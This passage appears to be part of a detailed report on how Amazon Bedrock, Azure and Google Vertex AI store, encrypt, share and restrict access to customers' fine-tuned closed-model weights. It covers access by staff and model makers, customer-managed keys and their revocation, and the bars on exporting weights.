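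Vertex AI then uploaded the adapter to another bucket, in a tenant project belonging to its prediction service, and created an endpoint in the customer's own project. When a request came in, the service fetched the adapter from this bucket, cached it to save time, and sent it with the prompt to a shared copy of the base model. The base model used the adapter for that request only and was otherwise unchanged. Google confirmed this sharing for the models it was offering in 2023, while Gemini's many endpoints only suggest it.

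Throughout the job, machines working for a single customer held a complete copy of Google's model. The stored training examples stay in the customer's bucket, as Google says in the same paper, but machines in a Google-run project have to read them.

Google's later statements are less specific. Google Cloud (2024) wrote in a privacy paper that what a model learns from a customer's data goes into an "adaptive layer in the customer's instance", while the main model stays frozen. The "instance" could be the tenant project or something else. The paper, published after Gemini's release, is at least consistent with the 2023 design.

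Google Cloud states in its overview of supervised fine-tuning that it stores a tuned Gemini model in the region of the tuning job. It adds that it may move the computation to "other US or EU regions" during training to find free chips, and that customers will not notice. Google doesn't state there whether a job that starts in Europe stays in Europe. Wherever the computation runs, the machines there need the base model and hold the new adapter in memory before it returns to the chosen region. Google's newer instructions for testing a tuned model also allow "us" and "eu" as a job's location, which would identify only a large group of data centres.

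After tuning a Gemini model, the customer sees an entry in the Model Registry, Google's catalogue of a project's models, under the model name that Google returns. The entry is under the customer's project number, but it doesn't give the customer a storage bucket containing the weights. Google Cloud's reference for tuning jobs includes a field for an output folder in the customer's storage, which is required for open models and unavailable for Gemini.

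The guides for tuning Gemini do not name the project or bucket that holds the weights. The best available guess is that Google keeps them in a project it manages and sets aside for one customer, as in its 2023 design, but it may have changed the design in the three years since.

### The customer's own users

On all three platforms a customer's employees can have permission to use a tuned model without being able to read the numbers in it.

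On Bedrock, the tuning job runs under a service role, an identity that the customer creates and allows Bedrock to adopt. AWS advises limiting this role's access to the training examples and the output location. The people who start jobs and the applications that call the finished model use other roles. A customer that encrypts the model with its own key can also specify in the key's rules which roles may run the model. Access to Nova's escrow buckets depends on permissions in the customer's account, and AWS lists a missing permission among the common reasons a second training job cannot find the first one's weights. Importing weights into Bedrock requires a service role that can read the escrow bucket.

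Google's system works similarly. By default, a tuning job runs as an agent that Google provides in the customer's project. The customer can instead use its own service account, an identity meant for software. Google Cloud then asks the customer to grant that account a tuning role and to let Google's agent create temporary credentials for it. The employee who starts the job needs permission to act as the chosen account. In the 2023 design, a customer could also set up a network perimeter around the endpoint so that only systems inside the perimeter could send it requests.

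Microsoft describes the boundary on Azure as the subscription together with the API credentials, the secret strings that programs send with each request. Someone who obtained the insurer's credentials could probably query its tuned model at the insurer's expense, and might get it to reveal fragments of old claims emails, but the credentials alone would not give them the weights.

### Other customers

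Every provider states that a tuned model is for one customer only. Microsoft makes tuned models available "exclusively for your use", and AWS limits an escrow bucket to the customer's own account. *Google Cloud's Approach to Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaganovich, Kanungo and Hanssen, 2023) states that adapter weights are available only to those who tuned them.

The providers achieve this with different amounts of separation. Google's 2023 design gave each customer project its own tenant project and bucket, so a mistake in one set of permissions would probably expose only one customer. The bucket names suggest a similar design for Nova. Microsoft mentions only logical isolation by subscription and credentials, so customers can't tell much about how many checks separate their files from someone else's.

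Customers' weights are less separated while a model is running. Where customers share a base model, an adapter trained on an insurer's emails and one trained on a bank's may be in the same machine's memory at once, and the serving software has to match each request to the right adapter. If it made a mistake, the bank could get answers from the insurer's model. None of the three companies appears to have reported such a mistake, though a customer might not recognise one. The section on leaks covers vulnerabilities that outside researchers have found in Vertex AI.

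On Google Cloud, a customer that owns a registry model can give another project permission to export it. Google Cloud's *Copy a model in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Registry* describes this for registry models in general.

### The model maker

A model maker that is a separate company from the cloud provider has no direct access to tuned weights on Bedrock, according to AWS, and very probably none on Azure. Microsoft says OpenAI cannot get customers' prompts, the model's answers, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or training data. That list omits tuned models, but Microsoft says separately that they are reserved for the customer's use. It also says the models it hosts do not interact with any service run by OpenAI. OpenAI therefore very probably cannot inspect a customer's tuned GPT-4.1, though Microsoft does not explicitly say so.

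On Vertex AI, customers do not seem to be able to tune closed models from outside makers. A table of security controls that Google Cloud published in October 2026 includes tuning under several Gemini models. For partner companies' models, it includes answering requests but not tuning. This is weaker evidence than a list of tunable models would be. The API does have a section for tuning third-party partner models, so Google could offer this without much new design.

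When a model's maker is also the cloud provider, nobody can promise that the maker has no access to the tuned weights, so the customer has to rely on separation inside the company. Google makes the more explicit commitments. Kaganovich and colleagues classify adapter weights as customer data, which Google promises not to use to improve its base models without permission. The 2023 paper applied its access rule to "anyone in Google", which would include the researchers who build Gemini.

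It is less clear who can reach tuned Nova weights. AWS bars "model providers" from the deployment accounts, and read literally, that includes Amazon's own Nova developers. But Amazon wrote the rule to reassure customers about other companies, and its data protection documentation doesn't cover Amazon's own models. Microsoft leaves the same gap for MAI, because it uses OpenAI as its example of a model provider and doesn't explain how the rule applies when the provider is Microsoft.

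### The cloud provider's staff

Someone at each provider must be able to repair the storage, so some employees can probably reach the tuned weights. The companies differ in how much they have published about the approvals those employees need and the records kept of their access.

Google has published the most about staff access. In the 2023 design, an employee who wanted to enter a customer's tenant project needed a valid business reason, such as helping to debug a problem or handling an outage. Google would log the request through Access Transparency, a service that shows customers what Google's staff did with their content. Many administrative tasks also required more than one person to authenticate. According to a footnote, Access Transparency would not cover the stage in which the adapter serves requests until the feature left preview.

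Coverage of tuning has since grown. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Access Transparency in Vertex AI* listed generative AI in general as a supported service, with no separate entry for model tuning and an exception for tuning vision models. By June 2026, Google Cloud listed "Vertex AI model tuning" as a supported service. Customers have to switch the logs on, and can do so only if their project belongs to an organisation, the top-level grouping that Google gives to companies.

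Some access never appears in them. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, in its April 2025 version, lists the cases:

- the law forbids Google to tell the customer
- the customer has itself given the Google employee access, in which case the customer's own audit logs record it
- the access doesn't target customer data, for example when staff look up the average size of records across many customers
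- the content is only a public identifier, such as a bucket's name
- the access comes from Google's standard automated systems

The last item matters most for tuned weights. Google's serving software has to read an adapter each time it uses it, possibly thousands of times a day, and a log of every reading would be useless, so the logs record what people do but not what approved programs do. To guard against rogue programs, Google's system checks that a job comes from code that several people have reviewed for security and privacy. An employee who wanted to copy adapters without leaving a log entry would need to get the copying code past those reviewers.

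The legal exception has a similar effect. If a court ordered Google to hand over a customer's tuned model and keep it secret, the customer's log would not show the access. Google Cloud still listed this exception in July 2026.

It is also unclear whether these logs cover adapters, because Google generates the logs when staff access content that the customer has "uploaded", and Google's machines produce the adapter. Kaganovich and colleagues' classification of adapter weights as customer data removes most of this doubt, and the addition of tuning to the supported services removes more. A direct statement that Google logs an employee opening an adapter file would be better evidence than either.

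A log shows customers only the access that has already happened. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes a separate service, Access Approval, that lets customers approve requests from Google's staff before access takes place. In 2024 Google wrote that it "will not and cannot" look at customer data without a legitimate need. The "cannot" was too strong, because Google's published rules cover who gets permission and what gets recorded, and someone has to judge whether a need is legitimate.

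Microsoft's most detailed access controls cover prompts and answers. If its monitoring system flags signs of abuse, authorised employees may read the text involved. They must look up individual requests by number, work from specially secured computers, and get time-limited approval from a team manager. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. Microsoft describes these controls only for flagged prompts and answers, and doesn't describe equivalent steps for an engineer who needs to open the storage that holds a tuned model.

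Microsoft's software also uses the weights on the company's own initiative, to run safety evaluations that prompt a tuned model for potentially harmful responses. The service logs only whether the model is deployable, so the insurer learns whether its model passed, but the log doesn't include the model's answers.

Amazon's Bedrock service team owns and operates the deployment accounts. In the document that establishes this, AWS does not describe the approvals that an individual engineer on that team needs, or any log of staff access that a customer can read. It recommends CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, for recording what happens on the customer's side. The statement that escrow buckets are accessible only to the customer's account can exclude other customers but not Amazon. AWS manages the account that holds the bucket, and SageMaker and Bedrock read the files whenever they run the model.

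Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. Google reports that independent auditors have checked its practices against international standards and certified many of its products, and that it also applies those practices to generative AI. This does not establish that an auditor examined how Google stores tuned weights. Microsoft refers customers to Azure's general compliance programme, and it is similarly unclear whether that covers the storage of tuned weights.

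Customers can confirm a few points themselves. Anyone who tunes Nova through SageMaker can find the escrow address in the output file and the storage charge on the bill. An Azure customer with approval to turn off the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring can check that the ContentLogging setting is "false", as it should be, but this setting covers prompts and answers, not weights. Google's access logs are more useful because customers can learn from them about events they did not know about, although Google writes the logs.

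### Claude on Bedrock, with three companies involved

Tuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, which is no longer offered, involved Anthropic, AWS and the customer. The table assumes that the insurer tuned the model in Amazon's Oregon region in 2025. AWS's rules cover Bedrock as a whole and do not mention Claude, so the table applies general statements to this one model. Entries marked "stated" are what AWS has written, and those marked "inferred" follow from it.

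| Item | Anthropic | Amazon | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Claude weights | Made them and delivered a copy | Runs its copy in an account closed to Anthropic (stated) | Can only send requests |
| Claims emails used for training | No access (inferred) | Bedrock reads them through a role the insurer creates (stated) | Owns the files |
| Training metrics | No access (inferred) | Writes them to the insurer's storage (stated) | Reads them |
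| Tuned weights | No access (inferred) | Stores them in a bucket it controls (stated) | Can run the model and choose who else may, but gets no file |
| Prompts and answers | No access (stated) | Processes them | Sends and receives them |
| Bedrock's logs | No access (stated) | Keeps them | Can log its own activity |

The insurer's tuned model is a version of Claude, but Anthropic could not have opened it, tested it or counted how many others like it existed without asking Amazon. If the insurer had complained to Anthropic about a bad answer, the insurer would have had to send the text, because Anthropic could not have looked it up. If Anthropic had found a flaw in Claude 3 Haiku and delivered a corrected model, the insurer's weights would probably have kept the flaw until the insurer tuned again.

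The insurer had the emails and could use the model. After the job, it could remove Bedrock's role so that Bedrock could no longer read its examples. Whatever the model had learned from them would remain in the tuned weights, in Amazon's storage.

Only Amazon had access to the base model, the examples and the tuned weights. Anthropic and the insurer could not have combined them without Amazon's help or a breach of its systems. Anthropic could rely on its contract with Amazon, and the insurer on Amazon's terms of service, but both depended on the same Bedrock team to follow those agreements. Anthropic's contract with Amazon is not public, and it may have given Anthropic the right to audit how Amazon handled the weights.

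Anthropic kept some control over how long the model stayed available, though it never had access to the account where the model was running. Since Claude 3 Haiku was retired in Oregon, the only way to keep using it there has been a private arrangement with Anthropic.

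## Encryption and control of the keys

The access rules described so far apply to employees and software that the provider supervises. Encryption can also give the customer some control. The provider needs a key to decrypt the stored weights, and on each platform customers can supply their own key for at least some tuned models and withdraw it later.

### Two keys for one file

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a short secret number, so that nobody without the key can read it. Microsoft uses the standard AES cipher with 256-bit (32-byte) keys. Anyone with the key could unscramble a 40-gigabyte model, so the provider has to guard the key as carefully as it would guard the weights.

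Cloud services commonly do this with envelope encryption, a term that appears in AWS's *Key Management* for the method SageMaker applies to its storage. The service encrypts the weights $W$ with a data key $K$ made for the purpose. A separate key service encrypts $K$ with a master key $M$. Storage then holds two scrambled items,

$$C = E_K(W) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{K} = E_M(K)$$

where $E_K(W)$ means $W$ encrypted with $K$. The service erases the readable copy of $K$. When it next needs the weights, it sends $\hat{K}$ to the key service, which checks that the requester has permission, decrypts $\hat{K}$ with $M$ and sends back $K$. The service can then turn $C$ back into $W$. The master key stays inside the key service throughout.

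The permissions the providers ask for fit this scheme. Bedrock needs permission to generate and decrypt data keys with the customer's master key, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. Azure needs permission to "wrap" and "unwrap" keys, its terms for encrypting and decrypting one key with another. Google Cloud's *CMEK* (customer-managed encryption keys) uses the term "key encryption key" for a master key.

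Some providers attach $\hat{K}$ to the encrypted file, while Azure Storage keeps the information it needs to recreate the data key, according to Journey of the Geek's *AI Foundry*, a cloud engineer's blog post.

With two keys, the key service handles only 32 bytes per file instead of gigabytes of weights. Replacing the master key also takes little work, since only $\hat{K}$ has to change. When an Azure customer moves to a new master key, Microsoft does not re-encrypt the stored data. But a thief who already has $K$ can still decrypt $C$ after the master key is replaced.

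### Default keys and the customer's own

By default, the provider controls the master key. Bedrock encrypts tuned models with keys that AWS owns, and AWS states that customers cannot view, manage or use these keys or audit their use. Google also owns and manages its default keys. According to Journey of the Geek, Microsoft generally holds its default master keys in a key vault in its own part of Azure and decides who can use them and when to replace them.

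A default key protects against someone who gets the files without access to the key service, for example by stealing a disk or exploiting a badly configured storage bucket. It doesn't restrict the provider, whose own software can request the data key at any time.

With a customer-managed key, the insurer creates the master key itself in Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS), Google's Cloud KMS or Microsoft's Azure Key Vault. It decides which people and services may use the key and can disable it, though the provider still runs the service that holds the key. Google also offers external keys, which the customer keeps in a system outside Google. If Google's platform cannot reach the external key, it rejects requests for anything encrypted with that key, and Google Cloud warns that access may take up to ten minutes to resume.

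Microsoft always encrypts stored data with its own keys, and a customer's key adds a second layer. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* calls this "double encryption at rest". Amazon does the same for Nova models that customers tune in SageMaker and then import, according to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*. For models tuned inside Bedrock, AWS presents its own key and the customer's as alternatives, so Amazon's layer may or may not remain when a customer uses their own key. Either way, Amazon would need the customer's key to decrypt the weights.

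The platforms also differ in how much one key covers. On Bedrock the customer chooses a key for each tuning job, so the insurer could use different keys for its claims and marketing models and later cut off access to only the claims model. On Azure one key covers the whole resource, so a customer that wants to control two tuned models separately would have to put them in separate resources from the start.

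The evidence is mixed on whether customers can use their own keys when tuning Gemini. Google Cloud lists BERT, T5 and image generation as the models whose tuning supports customer-managed keys. BERT and T5 are language models from 2018 and 2019, so the list may be old. It also excludes tuning on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Google has used to train Gemini. However, the code for tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash in Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* has an optional line for the customer's key, so customer keys probably worked for that model. Google's table of security controls has separate tuning entries for Gemini 3.5 Flash and the 2.5 models, and a customer should check the entry for its model before relying on a key.

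For training, Google Cloud requires the key to be in the same region as the resource and does not accept multi-region keys. A customer that chooses the broad location "eu" for a Gemini tuning job may therefore have no valid key.

### A customer's key on Bedrock, from the job to deletion

Suppose the insurer tunes Nova Lite on Bedrock and wants to use its own key. It creates the key in KMS and attaches a key policy, which lists the roles that may use the key and what each may do. The role that starts the tuning job needs permission to look up the key's details, generate data keys, decrypt them and create grants. A role that only sends requests to the finished model needs only permission to decrypt. AWS recommends adding a condition that the key works only for requests that arrive through Bedrock, so that an employee with permission to run the model can't use the key outside Bedrock.

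The insurer names the key when it submits the job. Bedrock then sends KMS a request for a primary grant, which is a delegated permission to use a key in another account. The grant lets Bedrock check that the key is valid, generate data keys, decrypt them and create further grants. It lasts as long as the model is in use, which could be years.

Bedrock uses the primary grant to create secondary grants for background work. AWS lists training, copying a model and setting up reserved capacity as such work. A secondary grant has fewer permissions than the primary grant and cannot create more grants. It ends when the task does, so it would no longer work if a machine used for the task were compromised later. For Nova models imported from SageMaker, AWS also creates secondary grants for on-demand inference.

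Bedrock also uses the key to control access to the model. It stores a small piece of encrypted text next to the tuned weights and decrypts it to confirm that the caller's role has access to the key. A caller therefore needs permission under the key policy as well as the ordinary permissions in the insurer's account.

The insurer can follow much of this in CloudTrail. AWS's sample entry for the creation of a primary grant lists the role that made the request, the time to the second, the key, and the four operations that the grant allows Bedrock to perform. With AWS-owned keys, none of these entries would be available.

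When the insurer deletes the model, the primary grant retires automatically and Bedrock loses its permission to use the key for that model. The key remains in the insurer's account, where it may still protect other models.

The primary grant has to last so long because Amazon keeps the finished Nova weights and needs the key whenever it loads the model, so the customer has to leave the permission open. AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning*, which does not mention Nova, describes a different arrangement in SageMaker for training models over several exchanges. There, the finished adapter goes to the customer's own bucket. SageMaker needs the key only during training, so all its grants retire when the job ends. It calls KMS for every file it reads or writes, and the log records which job made each call.

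### Customer keys for Nova in SageMaker

Customers who tuned Nova through SageMaker could not always use their own keys. In 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*, Amazon encrypted the tuned weights with keys that SageMaker managed, and its service-managed buckets did not "currently support" customer-managed keys. Customers could not open these buckets either.

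By 2026 that had changed. AWS now describes how a customer can provide a KMS key to encrypt weights in the Amazon-owned output bucket. The customer must supply the same key for later rounds of training and when importing the model into Bedrock. The person or program that starts the training job needs permission to create and retire grants, encrypt, and generate data keys. Giving those permissions to the role the job runs under isn't enough.

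Because the import requires the same key, any copy left in the escrow bucket is probably encrypted under the same master key as the copy in Bedrock. Disabling that key should lock both copies, while revoking only Bedrock's grant would probably leave the escrow copy readable to SageMaker. Customers who trained in 2025 may also have old escrow files encrypted under Amazon's keys, and a newer key would not affect those files unless Amazon re-encrypted them.

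### Withdrawing the key

The insurer might find that its model sometimes includes a claimant's name and diagnosis in an answer, a kind of leak AWS warns customers about, and want to stop the model immediately. If the insurer has its own key, the effect of withdrawing it depends on the platform.

| Service | Stated effect of withdrawing the key | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Bedrock can no longer access the tuned model | AWS, September 2026 |
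| Azure OpenAI | New tuning and new deployments fail, but deployed models keep answering | Microsoft, probably written in 2024 |
| Microsoft Foundry in general | Data encrypted with the key is inaccessible until the customer restores it | Microsoft, June 2026 |
| Vertex AI | The platform removes the deployed model if the customer disables the key | Google Cloud, October 2026 |
| OpenAI's own API | Existing tuned models stop working within an hour | OpenAI |

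On Bedrock, the insurer can revoke the grant or change the key policy, though AWS notes that a policy change may take a short time to spread through KMS. AWS's rule clearly applies to the stored file, but it is less clear whether it applies to a copy that Bedrock has already loaded, because the machine no longer needs the key to use it. If Bedrock repeats its check on callers for every request, disabling the key would block requests even while the weights are in memory. But if the insurer revokes only Bedrock's grant and leaves its own roles able to decrypt, the loaded model might keep responding for a while. AWS does not appear to have published how often the check runs.

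Microsoft states that after an Azure customer withdraws its key, deployed models "will continue to operate and serve traffic until those deployments are deleted". The customer can no longer download its training data, tune new models or deploy existing ones. To stop its faulty model, the insurer would have to delete the deployments through Azure's interface, then withdraw the key if it also wanted to prevent a new deployment. If it withdrew the key and assumed the problem was over, the model could go on disclosing claimants' details for weeks.

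This rule may be out of date. The text was still online in May 2026, but it includes a notice about changes planned for 2024, and newer guidance differs on other points. The older text requires an older system of permissions for the key vault, while Microsoft in June 2026 recommended role-based permissions. The older text also explains how to return to Microsoft's own keys, whereas Microsoft now says that Foundry projects cannot go back. The June guidance says only that encrypted data becomes inaccessible and doesn't mention deployed models, which could mean that they now stop or that Microsoft left the exception out.

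However, in April 2026 Microsoft still directed Azure OpenAI customers to separate instructions for setting up their keys, so the exception probably still applied then. Customers should assume it does when planning. They can check by tuning a small model in a separate resource, deploying it, withdrawing the key and sending a request. This test would be cheap with a Developer deployment.

Google has the clearest rule on what happens when a customer disables the key: Google Cloud says the model "will be auto-undeployed". The rule covers models on Vertex AI endpoints in general. Tuned Gemini models have endpoints, so it should apply to those encrypted with the customer's key, though Google does not confirm this for Gemini specifically.

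OpenAI says that customers of its own service can no longer use their previous fine-tuned models after revoking the key. A provider can therefore cut off tuned versions of OpenAI's models this way, so Microsoft's rule looks like a design choice. One plausible motive is reliability, since under Google's rule an administrator who disables the wrong key takes a working service offline.

Customers can easily lose access to their encrypted data by accident. On Azure, the resource reaches the key through a managed identity, an account that Azure maintains for it. Microsoft says that if the customer switches off this identity, all data encrypted with the key becomes inaccessible and features that depend on the data stop working. Moving the resource to a different company directory can also break the connection. Azure requires customers to turn on soft delete and purge protection, which keep a deleted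 key recoverable for a time.

Permanently losing a key would be worse for a tuned closed model than for most files, because the customer has no other copy of the weights. The customer would have to run the tuning job again, which would be possible only if the base model were still open to tuning. A customer that lost the key to a tuned Claude 3 Haiku after March 2026 could not have retrained the model in Bedrock's Oregon region.

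### Decryption during use

Reading the tuned weights requires the encrypted file $C$, the encrypted data key $\hat{K}$ and permission to use the master key $M$. The insurer controls only the permission. Even if it let its staff decrypt anything they submitted to KMS, they would have nothing to submit, because Amazon's storage holds both $C$ and $\hat{K}$. Amazon needs the insurer's permission to use $M$, so the insurer can stop Amazon from decrypting the file but cannot decrypt it itself. Microsoft says explicitly that customers who tune models through its catalogue can also use their own key but cannot download the tuned model.

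The provider must also decrypt the weights to run the model. The chip needs their actual values for its calculations, so they have to be readable somewhere in the machine. Google's customer-managed keys cover the model files behind an endpoint, but Google Cloud says this "does not include any in-memory data". Microsoft makes a broader exception, describing tuned models as "encrypted at rest (when not deployed for inferencing)".

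The qualification could be a loose way of making Google's point about memory. Read literally, it suggests that a deployed model also has an unencrypted copy in storage, perhaps on the disks of the machines that serve it. Microsoft's rule on withdrawn keys gives some support to there being a separate working copy. Servers restart and fail, and their replacements have to load the weights from somewhere. If a deployment can run indefinitely after the customer withdraws the key, Microsoft must either keep the weights in memory somewhere at all times or have a stored copy that opens without the customer's key, though Microsoft might still encrypt that copy with its own key. Microsoft has not described the mechanism, so this is an inference from two brief statements, one of them possibly out of date.

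A customer's key gives much less protection against the provider's own staff than against an outsider who copies files, because the model must be decrypted for use. An engineer who opened the stored weights through KMS would leave an entry in the customer's log, although it might look like Bedrock's routine work. An engineer or intruder who copied the weights from the memory of a running machine would not need KMS, and the log would show nothing unusual. A busy model is loaded in memory most of the time, and withdrawing the key does not remove copies already made.

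If a court demanded the tuned weights from Amazon while the insurer's grant was active, Amazon could technically decrypt them. On Google Cloud, an external key would make it harder for Google to comply with such an order once the customer had cut off access, because Google could not restore the key on its own. Until then, Google could decrypt the file.

A customer's key also protects the model maker, which has no say over it. If the insurer encrypts its tuned GPT-4.1 with its own key, a thief who reached Azure's storage would need one more key to open the model. But neither Microsoft nor OpenAI requires the insurer to do this, and OpenAI has no stated power to revoke the key. The key's coverage depends on the form of the weights. For an adapter, the customer's key covers the adapter, and the base model stays under whatever keys the provider uses for it. For a full-rank Nova model, the key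 covers a complete copy of Amazon's own model. If the insurer withdrew its key, Amazon could not open that stored copy, but it would still have the original Nova and every other customer's version.

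## Copying, sharing and exporting a tuned model

A customer can't decrypt its tuned weights, but it can move the model to another region or account within the platform, and on Azure even to another company's tenant. The provider moves the weights between machines it runs, and the customer handles only names and permissions. None of the three platforms appears to let customers export a closed model's tuned weights.

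### Moving a model on Bedrock

A tuned model on Bedrock starts out in one region of one account. Suppose the insurer tuned Nova Lite in its research account and wants the claims department to run it from a separate account. AWS's *Share a model for another account to use* requires both accounts to belong to the same organisation, a group of accounts under one management account. *Fulfill prerequisites to share models* also requires the organisation to have resource sharing switched on. The role that shares the model needs permissions for Bedrock and for Resource Access Manager, the AWS service that handles sharing. If the insurer encrypted the model with its own key, the claims account also needs permission to decrypt it.

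The claims department accepts the share and sees the model in its list, but it can't run the model until it copies it into the region where it wants to use it. AWS's *Copy a model to a Region* describes a copy job, for which the user picks a destination region, a name for the new model and, optionally, a new encryption key. Sharing creates no new file, but the copy job leaves a second set of weights in Amazon's storage, as it also does when an owner copies its own model to another region.

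The insurer can end the share later, and AWS then revokes the other account's access. It is less clear what happens to a copy the claims department has already made. According to AWS's *View information about shared models*, copied models appear among the recipient's own models but keep the status "Shared", so the copy may remain tied to the original permission. However, the copy is stored separately, possibly under the recipient's own key, so it seems more likely to survive. The owner should therefore plan for copies to outlast the share.

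The organisation rule also limits who can receive a model. Under AWS's service terms, last updated on 11 May 2026, an organisation may include only accounts used by the customer, its affiliates, its employees or subcontractors currently working for it, unless AWS authorises others. A consultancy that tunes a model for the insurer could hand it over this way during the contract, but it couldn't sell the same model to unrelated insurers. AWS allows one company to transfer a whole account to another, subject to conditions, so a buyer of the insurer's claims business could probably take over the account with the tuned models in it.

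### Moving a model on Azure

Microsoft allows more than this, letting a customer deploy a tuned OpenAI model in a different region, subscription or tenant (usually a different company) from the one where it trained the model. The web portal doesn't support moves between regions, so the customer's software has to send the request, naming the source and the destination. The destination region must also support fine-tuning. For a move between subscriptions, the identity making the request needs access to both.

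Moving a tuned model between tenants requires two tokens (temporary proofs of identity), one issued for each tenant. The request includes the destination's token in the usual place and the source's token in an extra field. The identity the tokens represent must have the "Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor" role on both the source and destination Azure resources. If the insurer's consultancy tuned GPT-4.1 mini in its own tenant, the insurer could deploy the result without joining the consultancy's organisation.

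This check shows that one identity has rights in both places, not that both companies have approved. An insurer's employee who held the role at work and also ran a small personal Azure tenant could probably meet both conditions alone. They would get a working deployment of the insurer's model, but not its weights. Microsoft reduces the risk a little by letting people with the Foundry User role train models but not deploy them. Deployment requires the Foundry Owner role or another role with the specific permission to deploy.

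Microsoft doesn't say whether deploying a tuned model in another region stores a second copy of the weights there. The weights must at least be in the memory of machines in that region. Microsoft promises that Standard deployments keep data in the region where they run, so a model tuned in Sweden and deployed as Standard in the United States presumably also has its working files there.

A separate function creates a lasting copy. Muralidharan (2025), in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*, announced that customers could copy checkpoints between regions and subscriptions within one tenant. The copy can be deployed or tuned further on its own, and deleting the original doesn't affect it. Replying to Sangle (2025), *How to deploy fine-tuned model in AI foundry to other subscriptions*, a Microsoft moderator explained that the receiving subscription generates an authorisation token, which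 the sending subscription then uses to call the copy function. The moderator still described the feature as a preview in November 2025.

Azure can also move weights before the customer asks for a copy. Standard training stays in the region of the customer's resource, but with the cheaper "Global" option, Microsoft copies the data and weights to whichever region does the training. The "Developer" option uses idle capacity and doesn't guarantee a location. The choice affects OpenAI as well as the insurer, because a training machine needs the base model, so machines outside the few regions that offer Standard training may also hold GPT-4.1 for tuning.

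### Google's registry and the moves compared

On Google Cloud, permission to export a registry model lets another project copy the model into its own registry, without downloading a file to the customer's disk. It is unclear whether this works for tuned Gemini models, because Google treats Gemini differently from customer-built models in other ways, such as where the output goes.

| Move | Main condition | Second stored copy |
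|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, share with another account | Same organisation; recipient accepts | No, until the recipient copies the model |
| Bedrock, copy to a region | Permission to run a copy job | Yes, as a separately named model |
| Azure, deploy in another region or subscription | Access to both ends | Not stated |
| Azure, deploy in another tenant | A token for each tenant and a role at both ends | Not stated |
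| Azure, copy a checkpoint | Same tenant; authorisation from the receiving side | Yes, and it survives deletion of the original |
| Azure, Global training | Customer picks the cheaper option | At least a temporary one in the training region |
| Vertex AI, copy in the registry | Permission from the model's owner | Probably, if the function accepts tuned Gemini |

### The bar on taking weights out

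Of the three companies, only Amazon has a contractual ban on extracting weights that is easy to find. AWS forbids customers and their users to extract, or try to extract, "any model, model parameters, or model weights" from its AI services, including Bedrock and the Nova models. Another rule forbids moving software obtained from AWS or its licensors outside the services without permission. Lawyers could dispute whether weights count as software, but the first rule covers weights explicitly.

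Microsoft explicitly says that customers can't download models they tune through its model catalogue. For OpenAI's models on Azure, the restriction seems to come from the lack of a download function. Microsoft's fine-tuning guide explains how to deploy a tuned model, copy its checkpoints to another resource, tune it again and delete it. Customers can work with the model through its identifier, but there is no command to download it as a file.

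Google's output-folder setting works only for open models, so a customer tuning Gemini has no way to request the model files, whether or not a contract also forbids it.

The difference between a missing export function and a written ban would matter if a fault exposed the weights. On Bedrock, an engineer who downloaded the insurer's weights during such a fault would break a specific term of the contract, even though the insurer had tuned the model. On the other two platforms, the provider might have to rely on more general rules about misuse.

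A customer could also try to reproduce the model without its weights, by collecting thousands of its answers and training an open model on them. Unless the service permits it, AWS also bans using its AI services to generate material for the express purpose of training another model. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock, which AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces, forbid using the service to train competing models. The insurer still owns its original emails and claim codes, so it would be simpler to tune an open model on those directly. It would lose whatever the closed base model did better, but for sorting mail that may not be much.

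### Keeping Nova's weights from the people training it

Amazon's problem is hardest with Nova on SageMaker, where customers choose the training settings and rent the machines. For supervised fine-tuning of Nova Pro, AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* lists six machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, 48 chips in all. These machines hold Amazon's model throughout the job, while the customer pays for them by the hour.

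Anyone who could log in to a training machine with full rights could read the weights from its disk or memory and copy them. In managed training jobs, Amazon blocks this by not letting customers log in. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* says that "due to security controls" customers can't open a remote session on the machine, even to check memory use or confirm that training is progressing.

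On the same page, AWS also rules out warm pools, which keep a SageMaker machine running after a job so that the customer's next job starts faster. AWS again cites security controls without more detail. The likely worry is that a machine waiting for its next job might still have Nova weights on it, and that job might be the customer's own code.

Parts of that page are probably out of date. It lists TensorBoard as the only supported tool for tracking training, but AWS now explains how to track Nova jobs with MLflow. Amazon may have relaxed other limits too, though there is no sign that it now permits logins.

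AWS's *Accessing your SageMaker HyperPod cluster nodes* says that customers connect to ordinary HyperPod machines as the root user, which can read and change everything. Amazon therefore requires a special kind of machine group for Nova, called a restricted instance group. AWS's *Creating a SageMaker HyperPod EKS cluster with restricted instance group (RIG)* includes this group in the setup for anyone customising Nova on HyperPod.

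The customer can still choose settings for a restricted instance group, including the number and type of machines, the role they run under and the network they connect to. AWS's list of these settings does not include a start-up script, which would let the customer run their own code on the machines before training begins.

Without logins, customers struggle to find out why a job is slow or has crashed. In March 2026 Amazon added a monitoring service for these groups (AWS News, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now provides comprehensive observability for Restricted Instance Groups*, 2026). It shows how busy the chips are, how much data passes between them, and how heavily the job uses the processors and storage. It also provides "curated" logs of training progress and errors. The word "curated" suggests that Amazon selects what customers see, and an unfiltered log could in principle contain pieces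 of the model.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer often writes the function that scores the model's answers. Amazon runs that function in the customer's own AWS environment. The training machines send out the answers and receive the scores, but the weights stay on those machines.

When the job ends, the weights go to the escrow bucket, and the customer has only the address of the weights. That is enough for ordinary engineering, because Amazon services pass the weights to one another at every stage, using the address and permission the customer supplies.

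These are Amazon's descriptions of its own controls. The controls block the obvious route, copying a file from a rented machine. To get the weights out, a customer would have to exploit a fault in the restricted environment or hide the weights in something it sends out, such as a log or an answer to be scored.

### Models whose weights are already public

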